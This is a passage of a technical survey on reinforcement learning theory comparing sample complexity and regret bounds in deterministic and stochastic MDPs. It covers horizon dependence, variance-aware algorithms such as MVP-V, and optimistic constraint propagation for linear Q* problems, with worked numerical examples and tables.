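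Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated how likely Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was to solve problems from the Math500 test before and after post-training. The post-trained version had higher success probabilities overall, but each version had an estimated probability of zero on its hardest problems.

A poor starting model may also require more computing time instead of more data. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies a related linear model and finds that an algorithm can need little data even if the pretrained model almost never produces a good response. However, the rarity of good responses sets a minimum running time for every algorithm in the paper's framework.

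## How the cost grows with the length of an episode

In the tree from the previous section, every extra step multiplies the number of states by A, so the number of episodes needed to learn grows exponentially with H. It grows much more slowly if the number of states stays fixed as episodes get longer. For stochastic MDPs, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy in order SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the higher of the two lower bounds by Domingues and colleagues. It applies when the total reward in an episode can be as high as H and the rewards and transition probabilities may differ at every step. Under the same conditions, an agent in a fully deterministic MDP needs at most SAH episodes, a bound that grows linearly with H rather than cubically.

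### Reward scale and changing dynamics

Two of the three powers of H come from the reward scale, as in the bandit hidden in a small MDP. If the total reward can reach H instead of 1, an error of ε is a fraction ε/H of that maximum, which turns 1/ε² into H²/ε². In a fully deterministic MDP, the reward scale doesn't affect the number of episodes.

The third power of H comes from dynamics that change at every step, so the agent has to learn a table of SAH entries instead of SA. The table is this size whether the dynamics are deterministic or stochastic.

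These two sources account for all of H³, which is surprising because estimation errors also accumulate over the episode. Suppose that the total reward is at most 1 and the dynamics are the same at every step. The correct rate for the number of episodes K is then SA/ε², but adding up the errors from each step gives a rate H times larger. With n samples of every state-action pair, the agent's estimate of the average value of the next state is off by about 1/√n, and over H steps these errors could add up to H/√n. The agent collects KH samples in K episodes, so n is KH/(SA) if they are spread evenly over the SA pairs. Setting H/√n equal to ε then gives K = SAH/ε². This calculation overstates the errors because it treats every step as if the entire reward were still uncertain.

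### The law of total variance

By the law of total variance, the variance of the total reward is a sum with one term per step. Each term is the variance that the random reward and next state add at that step, averaged over the states the agent might be in.

We can check this in the three-room house. Suppose the hall's left door leads to the red or the blue room with equal probability, and going right in the blue room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent goes left in the hall and then takes the better action. After the first step, the expected remaining reward is 1 in the red room or 0.6 in the blue room, which has a variance of 0.04. At the second step, the red room adds no variance and the blue room adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for an average of 0.12. The sum is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. We get the same variance directly from the total reward, which is 1 with probability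 0.8 and 0 otherwise: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

A total reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the contributions of the H steps to that variance sum to at most 1/4, however long the episode is. The error at each step is about σ/√n, where σ² is that step's contribution. Because the H values of σ² sum to at most 1/4, the values of σ sum to at most √H/2. The accumulated error is therefore of order √(H/n) instead of H/√n. Substituting n = KH/(SA) cancels H, and setting the error to ε gives K of order SA/ε².

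(Real experience isn't spread evenly. The full proofs weight each error by how often the agent visits the pair, so pairs that are hard to reach also matter less.)

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses this argument to improve UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus to each estimated value to account for uncertainty. The first version calculates the bonus as if the total future reward could be anywhere between 0 and H. The second bases it on how much the estimated values of the observed next states vary. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step and each reward is at most 1, this change reduces the main term of the regret bound from H^1.5·√(SAK) to H·√(SAK). The corresponding bound on sample complexity falls by a factor of H.

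The table shows the rate for each combination, in episodes and for small ε, without constants and logarithms.

| Reward limit | Dynamics | Fully deterministic | Random, errors simply added | Random, with total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in total | constant | SA | SAH/ε² | SA/ε² |
| 1 in total | change every step | SAH | SAH²/ε² | SAH/ε² |
| 1 per step | constant | SA | SAH³/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
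| 1 per step | change every step | SAH | SAH⁴/ε² | SAH³/ε² |

The same calculation explains why noisy rewards raise the sample complexity less than random transitions do. A noisy reward between 0 and 1 adds a variance of at most 1/4, so H of them add at most H/4. A single random transition can determine whether the agent collects H further rewards or none, which adds a variance of order H². This difference is why the SAH²/ε² that Tirinzoni and colleagues found for deterministic transitions with noisy rewards is smaller by a factor of H than the SAH³/ε² for random transitions.

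Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application*, derive similar rates by treating a random MDP as an average over deterministic ones. Drawing one next state for every combination of state, action and step gives a deterministic MDP, which they call a world. In each world, a policy has an exact total reward between 0 and H. With n samples per combination, the agent can build n separate worlds and average the policy's total reward over them. The error in this average is about H/√n, with no extra factor for accumulated error.

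This holds for a policy chosen in advance. A learner that picks the policy that looks best in its data tends to pick one that was lucky at many steps, so it needs accurate estimates for all A^(SH) deterministic policies at once. The logarithm of that number, SH log A, contributes another factor of H and a factor of S that sharper proofs avoid. If the MDP is deterministic, all the worlds are identical and n = 1 is enough.

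### When learning begins to pay off

The rate of SAH³/ε² comes from a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes. Regret is at most H per episode, so the bound is informative only once it falls below HK, which happens after SAH episodes. With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 50, that is 20,000 episodes. In a fully deterministic MDP, an optimistic learner has no suboptimal episodes after the first 20,000.

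Earlier algorithms needed many more episodes to reach the optimal rate. UCBVI's guarantee matches it only from about S³AH³ episodes on, or 5 × 10¹¹ in this example. An earlier guarantee is difficult because a model of the transitions has on the order of S²AH probabilities, far more than the agent has samples, and the agent's value estimates depend on the same data as the model. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds from the first episode. Their algorithm recomputes an entry in the model only when its number of visits has doubled, which limits how many different models the analysis has to cover.

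They also show that if the randomness nearly vanishes, the regret falls to order SAH², and that no algorithm can avoid this remaining regret. It equals the regret from filling the table in the deterministic case, which has SAH entries and a loss of up to H for each.

### Why the discounted rate is also a cube

For discounted problems with a generative model, the rate is SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to the logarithm that Zurek and Chen settled. This rate counts samples instead of episodes, and the dynamics are constant. The matching episodic rate is therefore the one for constant dynamics, where SAH²/ε² episodes of H steps each come to SAH³/ε² steps. The discounted rate has the same third power, with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, in place of H.

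Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, brought the upper bound down from the fourth power to the third. They used the fact that the variance of the discounted total follows a recursion like the Bellman equation:

Var(s, a) = σ²(s, a) + γ² · (average of Var at the next state and action).

The variance of the return satisfies a Bellman equation in which the variance σ² added by the next step replaces the reward. Simply adding the errors from each step gives a total error of order 1/((1 − γ)²√n). Using the equation for the variance reduces this to order 1/((1 − γ)^1.5·√n), so the number of samples n required for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. For γ = 0.99, this is 100 times fewer samples than the simple sum would require.

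A single-state example shows why the cube is necessary. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself with probability p, and otherwise to a state that never gives a reward. Its value is 1/(1 − γp). With γ = p = 0.9, the value is about 5.3, and the learner needs about 56 samples to reduce the typical error in its estimate to 1. With γ = p = 0.99, the value is about 50, and the same accuracy takes about 62,000 samples. The number of steps that matter grows tenfold, and the number of samples grows about a thousandfold. The lower-bound construction of Azar and colleagues also relies on states that usually lead back to themselves, so that a small error in one probability affects many future steps. If the transitions are deterministic, p is either 0 or 1, and the learner needs only one sample to find the value for any γ.

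### The open problem of Jiang and Agarwal

With a total reward of at most 1 and constant dynamics, the argument from total variance suggests that H should vanish from the leading term. A result this strong for all ε took several years to prove. At the 2018 Conference on Learning Theory, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether long episodes make learning harder once the rewards are on a common scale. They conjectured that the agent needs at least order SAH/ε² episodes. The natural comparison is the contextual bandit, an MDP with H = 1, where the agent sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward. There it needs order SA/ε² trials.

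The two common ways to put rewards on this scale are to cap each reward at 1/H and to cap only the total at 1. The second is more general because it allows a single step to bring the entire reward, as in the chain with a reward at the far end. Dividing all rewards by H lets an algorithm designed for the first handle the second, but the algorithm must then reach an error of ε/H to achieve an error of ε on the original scale, which takes H² times as many episodes.

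The bounds known in 2018 and 2019 had a second term, which grew with H. Zanette and Brunskill's EULER algorithm needs SA/ε² episodes plus a term that includes S^1.5·A·H^1.5/ε. With S = 100, A = 4, ε = 0.05 and H = 10,000, the first term is 160,000 and the second is 80 billion. The first term is the larger one only if ε is very small, but in long control tasks people usually care about an ε much larger than 1/H.

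There was reason to doubt the conjecture. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending all further reward each time the agent takes it. If the agent takes it at every step, this risk hardly matters in an episode of 10 steps, but in an episode of 1,000 steps the chance of losing further reward is 63%. An agent needs about 1,000 tries to notice such a risk, and an episode of 1,000 steps provides that many. Longer episodes therefore make smaller probabilities important but also supply the data to estimate them. If the risk could be different at every step, each episode would provide only one sample of each step's risk, which is why changing dynamics do increase the sample complexity by a factor of H.

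In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted the conjecture with a bound of about S⁵A⁴·log³H/ε³ episodes. They first round all transition probabilities and rewards to a fine grid and take an optimal policy for every MDP on the grid. One of these policies is near-optimal for the real MDP. The number of policies is enormous, but the amount of data the agent needs to compare them depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows only with log H.

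The agent can't play every policy on the list, so it reuses its records. For each state-action pair, it keeps the observed outcomes in order. To simulate a policy, it takes a pair's first unused outcome each time the policy calls for that pair, which gives exactly the same distribution of episodes as real play. It plays a real episode only if the records would run out too often. In a deterministic MDP, one recorded outcome per pair would be enough for every simulation.

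This method takes exponential computing time. Within months, *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) presented a fast algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation. It needs SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, times powers of logarithms that include log H. For ε below about 1/S, this matches the number of episodes needed for the contextual bandit, up to those logarithms.

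Like UCBVI, the algorithm adds bonuses to keep its estimates optimistic. Earlier versions needed an extra bonus to correct for using estimated instead of true values at the next step, and controlling those corrections over H steps introduced a factor of H. Zhang and colleagues choose the constants in the bonus so that a higher estimate for the next state can never lower the estimate for the current one. Optimism at the last step then carries over to all earlier steps without any correction. They also bound the total variance by relating the variance of the values to the variance of their squares, then of their fourth powers, and so on. About log H rounds are enough, and the method doesn't require working backwards through the episode.

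### Removing the logarithm

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even the dependence on log H is unnecessary. This was difficult to prove because the best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose that staying in a room gives a reward of 1/H per step, while leaving gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then leave, for a total of 2 − 1/H. A stationary policy, which takes the same action in a room at every step, collects at most 1 if it is deterministic. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, but only A^S of them are stationary, whatever the horizon. Li and colleagues proved that an agent that plays every stationary policy often enough gathers the data to evaluate all the other policies. Because the agent goes through every stationary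 policy, the bound is exponential in S, at (SA)^(O(S))/ε⁵ episodes. With a generative model, they need about S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H samples.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, then made the bound polynomial in S and A, at about S⁹A³/ε² episodes. One source of log H in their earlier analysis was the repeated squaring, which a different inequality could replace. The other, which was harder to remove, was the number of times the agent can halve its uncertainty about a state-action pair. An agent that visits a pair up to KH times can do this roughly log(KH) times, and each halving adds to the regret bound. If H is as large as 2^K, this makes the bound useless. The new algorithm therefore begins with a stage in which, for each pair, the agent uses one stationary policy to reach the state and a second to visit the pair as often as possible. After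 that, the number of visits can grow only by a factor that doesn't depend on H.

The last column of the next table gives the number of episodes for S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.05, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Episodes | Dependence on H | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully deterministic MDP | SA | none | 400 |
| Contextual bandit, lower bound | SA/ε² | none | 160,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | log³H | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
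| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | powers of log H | 960,000 |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^(O(S))/ε⁵ | none | over 10²⁶⁰, if the exponent is S |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 3 × 10²² |

The bounds that don't depend on H are only of theoretical interest. Even for H = 10¹⁰⁰, the natural logarithm of H is about 230, so a few factors of log H increase a bound far less than the extra powers of S and A in the H-free bounds. The 2020 bound is the useful one, and under it randomness multiplies the sample complexity by about 1/ε² for small ε, nearly independent of the horizon. These results don't automatically carry over to large state spaces with linear features, where random transitions can bring back an exponential dependence on H.

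### Episodes and steps

"Horizon-free" refers to the number of episodes. Each episode still lasts H steps, so for a fixed number of episodes, the total number of steps grows in proportion to H. Over 160,000 episodes, the agent takes 1.6 million steps if H = 10 and 160 million if H = 1,000. Over 400 episodes, a learner in a deterministic MDP takes 4,000 steps if H = 10 and 400,000 if H = 1,000.

With a generative model, the two settings differ even more. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs at least order H samples to find a near-optimal policy in a stochastic MDP. The action with a 1 in 1,000 risk shows why, since a learner has to sample it about 1,000 times to distinguish it from a safe one. In a fully deterministic MDP, SA samples are enough for any horizon.

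Different results can look identical if their units are ignored. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order SAH³·log(1/δ)/ε² single samples for a generative model. The online rate of Domingues and colleagues has the same expression but counts episodes of H steps. In the online construction, only one transition per episode is informative, and a generative model lets the learner skip the other steps.

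These rates are for carefully designed algorithms, and common training methods can depend on the horizon in other ways. Policy-gradient methods, for example, make the actions from successful episodes more likely. If the only reward comes at the end, every action gets the same signal, whether or not it contributed to the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that the resulting variance in the updates follows no universal rule based on the horizon alone, because it also depends on the distribution of episodes, the correlation between updates for different actions, and the baseline subtracted from the reward. This variance is present even in a fully deterministic MDP, because the agent samples its actions at random.

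## Variance as a measure between the two settings

Most problems are neither fully deterministic nor as random as the worst case. A robot whose wheels slip once in a thousand moves is nearly deterministic, but an agent that relies on one sample of each state-action pair could still learn the wrong outcome for an action. An agent designed for the worst case would collect far more data than it needs. Theorists therefore measure randomness by its variance and look for algorithms that have lower regret when the variance is lower and don't need to be given the variance in advance.

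### Three measures

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, start from how much one action can surprise an agent that knows the optimal value function:

v(s, a) = variance of the reward + variance of V*(s′).

If the problem changes over time, v also depends on the step. The maximum per-step conditional variance, Var_step, is the largest v anywhere in the MDP. In the random version of the three-room house from the previous section, the hall's left door and the reward in the blue room are unpredictable. There, v is 0.04 for going left in the hall, 0.24 for going right in the blue room and 0 for everything else, so Var_step is 0.24.

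A bound based on H·Var_step assigns every step the variance of the most random one. Zhou and colleagues introduced two finer measures. One is the total multi-step conditional variance, Var_path, which adds up v over the states and actions the agent visits. In the house, an episode that goes left into the blue room and then right has a total of 0.28, and one that goes left into the red room has 0.04.

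The maximum policy-value variance, Var_policy, is the largest variance of the total reward over all policies and starting states. In the house it is 0.25. A poor policy attains this value by going left in the hall and left again in either room, which earns 1 in the red room and nothing in the blue room.

All three measures are zero in a fully deterministic MDP, but Var_path can also be zero in a very random one. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, one action in each state gives a reward of 1/H, the others give none, and every action leads to a uniformly random state. All states are equally valuable, so v is zero everywhere. Var_policy is positive because a policy that chooses the wrong action in some states collects more reward in some episodes than in others. For H = 10, the total reward of a policy that chooses wrongly in half the states has a variance of 0.0225. Var_path is the better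 measure here because one visit to each state and action reveals the exact rewards, and the transitions don't matter.

In their second example, Var_path can instead be much larger than Var_policy. The first state leads with a small probability p to a coin flip that gives a total reward of 1 or 0, and otherwise to a region without rewards. An episode that reaches the coin has a Var_path of at least 1/4. But if every episode begins in the first state, Var_policy is at most p/2, or 0.005 for p = 0.01. The difference largely disappears over many episodes, because only about one in a hundred reaches the coin, and the average Var_path is also about 0.005.

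### Regret bounds for EULER, MVP and MVP-V

Zanette and Brunskill's algorithm EULER is optimistic, like UCBVI, and its uncertainty bonus depends on the observed variance of the next state's value. The average of n samples with variance v is typically off by about √(v/n), plus a correction of order 1/n. After 100 visits with v = 0.01, both terms are about 0.01, whereas a bonus that ignores the variance would be about 0.1.

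The table compares EULER with Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), Zhang and colleagues' algorithm from the previous section, and with MVP-V, Zhou and colleagues' variant of it. The total reward is at most 1, the dynamics are constant, and Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Var_path is the sum over all K episodes. The table omits logarithms and constants.

| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret | Remaining term |
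|---|---|---|
| EULER | √(min(H·Var_step, 1)·SAK) | S²AH² + S^1.5·AH^2.5 |
| MVP | √(SAK) | S²A |
| MVP-V | √(min(Var_path, Var_policy·K)·SA) | ΓSA |

(Later papers give EULER's remaining term with other powers of H, partly because some of them rescale the rewards.)

MVP is nearly optimal in the worst case, but its bound does not improve when the process is deterministic. One reason is that its bonus uses the average reward in place of the reward's variance. If a reward is always 0.5, this part of the bonus is still about 0.07 after 100 visits. MVP-V uses the observed variance of the reward, which is zero in this case.

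The other two improvements are in the proof. By the law of total variance, the values of v in an episode add up to at most 1/4 on average if the agent acts optimally, but a single episode can have a much larger sum. For example, suppose the agent's expected total reward swings between 1/4 and 3/4. It rises from 1/4 to 3/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise drops to 0 and stays there. It falls from 3/4 to 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise rises to 1 and stays there. Each swing has a variance of 1/8, so 20 swings in an episode add up to 2.5. In principle, the sum can grow in proportion to H.

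The usual concentration inequalities depend on the largest possible value, so using them would bring H back into the bound. But long runs of swings are rare, and 20 in a row have a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode's sum exceeds a level that depends only logarithmically on H. They truncate the sums at that level and apply the inequality to the truncated values.

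The remaining improvement comes from accounting for next states that can never occur. MVP's proof allows for an error in the estimated probability of each of the S next states, for all SA state-action pairs, which produces the term S²A. But if an action can't lead to some state, the agent never observes that transition, and its estimate of zero is exact. Only Γ next states per action can cause errors, so the term falls to ΓSA. In a deterministic MDP, Γ is 1 and the regret is of order SA, which is optimal.

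### From 20,000 to 400

This example uses S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and K = 1,000,000, and assumes that each action in the random problems has at most two possible next states. The largest possible variance is 1/4, but these bounds ignore constants, so the usual worst case uses 1 instead. The intermediate case has a variance of 0.01, so the total reward typically varies by about 0.1 between episodes.

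| Algorithm | Worst case | Variance 0.01 | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EULER | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| MVP | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| MVP-V | 20,800 | 2,800 | 400 |

The leading term of MVP-V is 20,000 in the worst case, 2,000 in the intermediate case and 0 in the deterministic case. The remaining term adds 800 to the first two and 400 to the third. If every action could lead to all 100 states, the remaining term would be 40,000 and the worst-case total would be 60,000, the same as for MVP. MVP's leading term exceeds its remaining term only after S³A = 4 million episodes. A newer algorithm from *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes even the logarithm of H, but has a remaining term of S⁸A³.

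EULER's general bound exceeds 1,000,000, the largest possible regret over this many episodes, so it guarantees nothing here. The figure of 40,000 for the deterministic case comes from a separate analysis by Zanette and Brunskill, which gives a regret of order SAH².

The two terms of MVP-V are equal when the variance is Γ²SA/K, which is 0.0016 in this example. Reducing the variance below that level helps little, because most of the regret then comes from exploring the problem rather than from its randomness. Since the threshold is proportional to 1/K, a small amount of randomness that hardly matters in a short experiment can cause most of the regret in a long one.

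The leading term of MVP-V's regret bound can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. Zhou and colleagues prove that if K is at least SA, then for every algorithm and every variance level 𝒱 up to a constant, there is an MDP with that variance in which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √(𝒱·SAK).

An agent that doesn't know its environment is deterministic can't rule out a rare alternative outcome after one visit to a state and action. MVP-V's bonus therefore includes a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits, even if the observed variance is zero. With the published constants and δ = 0.05, this term is about 300,000/n in the example, so an estimate can't fall below its starting value of 1 until the agent has tried that action in that state about 300,000 times. The version of R-MAX for fully deterministic MDPs needs only one visit because it assumes determinism.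 In practice, one would tune the size of MVP-V's bonus.

### Rare states and problems without resets

Regret bounds can also combine variance with suboptimality gaps. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, the regret eventually grows with log K instead of √K. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound for a version of MVP. Its terms for suboptimal actions have the form variance/gap · log K, and a lower bound matches them up to logarithmic factors.

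The paper uses a new measure of variance, the maximum conditional total variance, which is the largest expected sum of v in an episode, given that the agent passes through a particular state at a particular step. This condition is necessary because an agent may rarely reach the states where variance is high. For example, an agent might enter a room in only 1% of episodes and find two coins there with slightly different probabilities of giving a reward of 1. Measured from the start of an episode, the variance is at most about 0.01. Inside the room, however, the agent faces the full variance of a coin flip, so it needs as many flips to find the better coin as it would if it entered the room in every episode. Collecting those flips takes about 100 times as many episodes, but the total loss is roughly the same. Such rooms have little effect on worst-case bounds for a fixed K, but long-run bounds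 have to account for them.

The results so far are for episodes that end and restart. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives the first optimal variance-dependent bounds for agents that run forever. When the MDP is deterministic, the new regret bound is nearly constant in the number of steps, while an earlier variance-dependent bound for this setting still grew with its square root.

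When the variance is zero, the only term left in the bound depends on B, here the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. If the agent knows B, this term is of order B·S²A. If it doesn't, no algorithm can guarantee a term below order B²SA. Knowing B in advance is therefore especially relevant to deterministic problems, where this term is the whole bound.

### Algorithms that store no model

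EULER, MVP and MVP-V keep a table of transition frequencies, whose size grows with S². Model-free algorithms such as Q-learning store only value estimates, so they need memory proportional to S, but they adapt less easily to low variance.

Model-free algorithms mix old and new data in their estimates, and the old data reflect value estimates that the agent has since corrected. Zhou and colleagues' model-free algorithm, UCB-Advantage-V, reduces this problem by measuring changes relative to reference values. Updating the references too often would waste data, and updating them too rarely would leave them biased. The algorithm updates them each time the number of visits grows by a fixed factor and stops after a preset number of updates.

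The resulting bound has the optimal leading term, but also a second term of order (H¹⁵S⁵A³K)^(1/4), which grows with K even in a deterministic MDP. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and rewards of up to 1 per step, this term exceeds the largest possible regret until K reaches about 40 million episodes. With the same S, A and H, an optimistic learner like the one in the 50-state chain, which also stored no model, would have at most SAH = 4,000 failed episodes. But it replaces each estimate with the latest outcome, which is safe only if outcomes never vary.

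Zhou and colleagues left open whether a model-free algorithm for stochastic problems can have constant regret in deterministic ones. Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to constant regret with their algorithm UCB-Bernstein+. If the transitions and rewards are deterministic and the smallest gap is Δ, its expected regret is at most of order H^(16/3)·SA/Δ^(1/3), and K appears only in logarithmic factors. Comparable earlier bounds grew with 1/Δ, so a gap 1,000 times smaller made them 1,000 times larger, while it makes this bound 10 times larger.

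That is still far from the deterministic optimum, which doesn't depend on the gap. More generally, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether model-free methods can match the best model-based ones in every regime while still using less memory.

### Second-order bounds for large state spaces

A bound that grows with S is useless if the state space is huge. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, replace the table with a class of candidate transition models, one of which is assumed to be correct. The agent knows the rewards and the starting state. Before each episode, it takes these steps:

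1. It computes how probable each candidate makes all the transitions observed so far (its likelihood).
2. It keeps the candidates whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best one.
3. Among all policies and remaining candidates, it picks the pair with the highest predicted total reward, and plays that policy.

The algorithm combines maximum-likelihood estimation with optimistic planning and never estimates a variance. It still adapts to low variance because wrong models are easier to reject when outcomes are predictable. With 1,000 candidate models, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the log-likelihood margin for rejecting a candidate is about 95. Suppose an action always leads to the same state, and a candidate gives that state a probability of only 0.99. Each try lowers the candidate's log-likelihood by about 0.01 relative to the true model, so about 9,500 tries rule it out. If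 the true probability is 1/2 and the candidate has 0.51, the error is equally large, but the average shortfall per try is only 0.0002, so ruling it out takes about 475,000 tries. An error of size q takes on the order of 1/q tries to detect in the first case and 1/q² in the second.

Without logarithms, the regret is of order

√(d_E · L · ΣVar(πₖ)) + d_E · L,

where Var(πₖ) is the variance of the total reward under the policy played in episode k, and L is the logarithm of the number of candidates. The eluder dimension d_E measures how many informative observations a class of functions can require before its predictions are pinned down. Bounds of this kind are called second-order because they depend on the variance. A first-order bound depends on the average reward of the best policy instead. For totals between 0 and 1, the variance is never larger than the average, so the second-order bound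 is at least as good. Unlike Var_policy, it also ignores policies that the agent never plays.

If the transitions are deterministic, the first term disappears and the regret grows only logarithmically with K. The agent here doesn't have to learn the rewards, so this is consistent with the result of Tirinzoni and colleagues that noisy rewards alone bring back the factor 1/ε².

The bound of Wang and colleagues is more general but looser for a table of states, where it becomes S^1.5·A·√(ΣVar(πₖ)) + S³A². For S = 100 and A = 4, the second term is 16 million, compared with 400 for MVP-V in a deterministic MDP. The analysis also leaves out computation, and step 3 can require an enormous amount of it.

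Later work extends the approach to other settings. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) obtains similar bounds for systems that evolve continuously instead of in steps. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) covers models that compute next-state probabilities from weighted sums of features. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives second-order bounds for small state spaces when the agent knows the transitions, including when an adversary controls the feedback.

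### What variance does not measure

Low variance reduces the number of samples needed for estimation, but it does not make the reward easier to find. In the tree with two actions and 50 steps, all the variance measures are zero, yet the agent may need on the order of 10¹⁵ episodes. MVP-V's bound accounts for this only through its variance-independent term, which grows with the number of states. Finding the better of two coins when its advantage is 0.1 takes only a few thousand flips, even though the variance is nearly as large as possible. Variance is therefore a poor way to rank different problems by difficulty. It is more informative about how much harder a given problem becomes with added noise.

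With function approximation, the eluder dimension replaces SA. It is at most SA for a table and can be much smaller for a class of models that generalizes well across states. But if the class includes every possible location of the reward path in the tree, generalization doesn't help, and the agent again has to search for the path.

Wang and colleagues also analyze offline learning, in which the agent learns from K recorded episodes and can't explore. A coefficient C measures how poorly the recordings cover the states and actions of the target policy, which the agent is meant to match. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learned policy falls short of the target by about √(C·Var/K) + C/K, where Var is the variance of the target policy's total reward. For C = 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, learning takes about 1,000 episodes if the variance is zero and on the order of 100,000 if it is as large as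 possible. If the recordings omit the part of the environment that contains the reward, C can be infinite, and reducing the variance can't make up for the missing data.

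## Linear value functions: exact rewards against noisy rewards

When a problem has too many states for a table, good features may be able to take its place. In the linear Q* problem, linear realizability holds for Q*. The agent knows the list φ(s, a) of d features for every state and action, and some unknown list of weights θ* satisfies

Q*(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ*

exactly, where the dot stands for the weighted sum of the features. The hope is that it can find a good policy at a cost polynomial in d and H, whatever the number of states.

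When H = 1, Q* is the expected reward. If rewards are exact, the agent can try d actions with linearly independent features, solve d equations for θ*, and predict every other reward. If rewards are noisy, it can average repeated trials at a few well-chosen state-action pairs. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that a number of samples polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε² is enough, however many states and actions there are.

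Longer episodes are harder because the agent can't observe Q* directly. It sees the reward for an action, but the rest of the Q-value is the most reward it could expect to collect afterwards, which it is still learning. The agent can overcome this difficulty in a fully deterministic MDP, but not always when the rewards at the last step are noisy, even if everything else is deterministic.

### Optimistic constraint propagation

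Wen and Van Roy solved the exact case with OCP, the method that reached the end of the 50-state chain in about 900 episodes. The agent starts with a set of candidate Q-functions that includes Q*. For linear functions, each candidate is a list of weights. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. In every state, the agent computes the highest value that any remaining candidate gives to each action, and takes the action for which this value is largest.
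2. After the episode, it works out an interval for the Q-value of each action it took. The upper end is the reward plus the highest value that any candidate gives to the best action in the next state. The lower end is the reward plus the lowest such value. At the last step there is no next state, so both ends equal the reward.
3. It discards every candidate that falls outside one of these intervals.

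In the three-room house, the weights of the two features are the values of going left (in the hall or the red room) and going right (in the hall or the blue room). The agent initially knows only that both weights are between 0 and 1, so either door in the hall could be worth 1, and it happens to go right. It goes right again in the blue room and earns 0.6. This was the last step, so the second weight must be 0.6. The interval for the hall runs from 0 to 1 and rules out nothing. In the second episode, going right in the hall is worth 0.6, but going left could still be worth 1, so the agent goes left twice, earns 1 and now knows both weights. Only one episode was suboptimal, and the agent never tried the two unrewarded actions.

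### Why there are at most d suboptimal episodes

The proof has three parts. The first shows that the agent never discards Q*. An action's true Q-value is its exact reward plus the true value of the next state. While Q* is still a candidate, the next state's true value lies between the lowest and highest candidate values for that state, so Q* satisfies every new constraint.

The second part uses a list of actions whose Q-values the agent knows exactly. If another action's features are a linear combination of the features on the list, its Q-value is the same combination of the known Q-values, and every remaining candidate gives it that value. Whenever the agent chooses such an action, the action is optimal, because its optimistic value equals its true value, no other action has a higher optimistic value, and no action's true value exceeds its optimistic value.

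The third part goes through an episode backwards. If the features of every action the agent took were linear combinations of those on the list, every action was optimal and the episode earned the maximum. Otherwise, the agent finds the last action whose features were independent of those on the list. All later actions were optimal and had known values, so the agent knows the exact value of the next state. Adding the reward gives the exact Q-value of this action, and the list grows by one. A list of independent vectors in d dimensions can't have more than d entries, so at most d episodes can be suboptimal. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, and the starting state can be different in every episode.

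The third part needs exact rewards because a single observation has to give a true equation for θ*. A noisy reward would give a false equation, which might lead the agent to discard the true weights.

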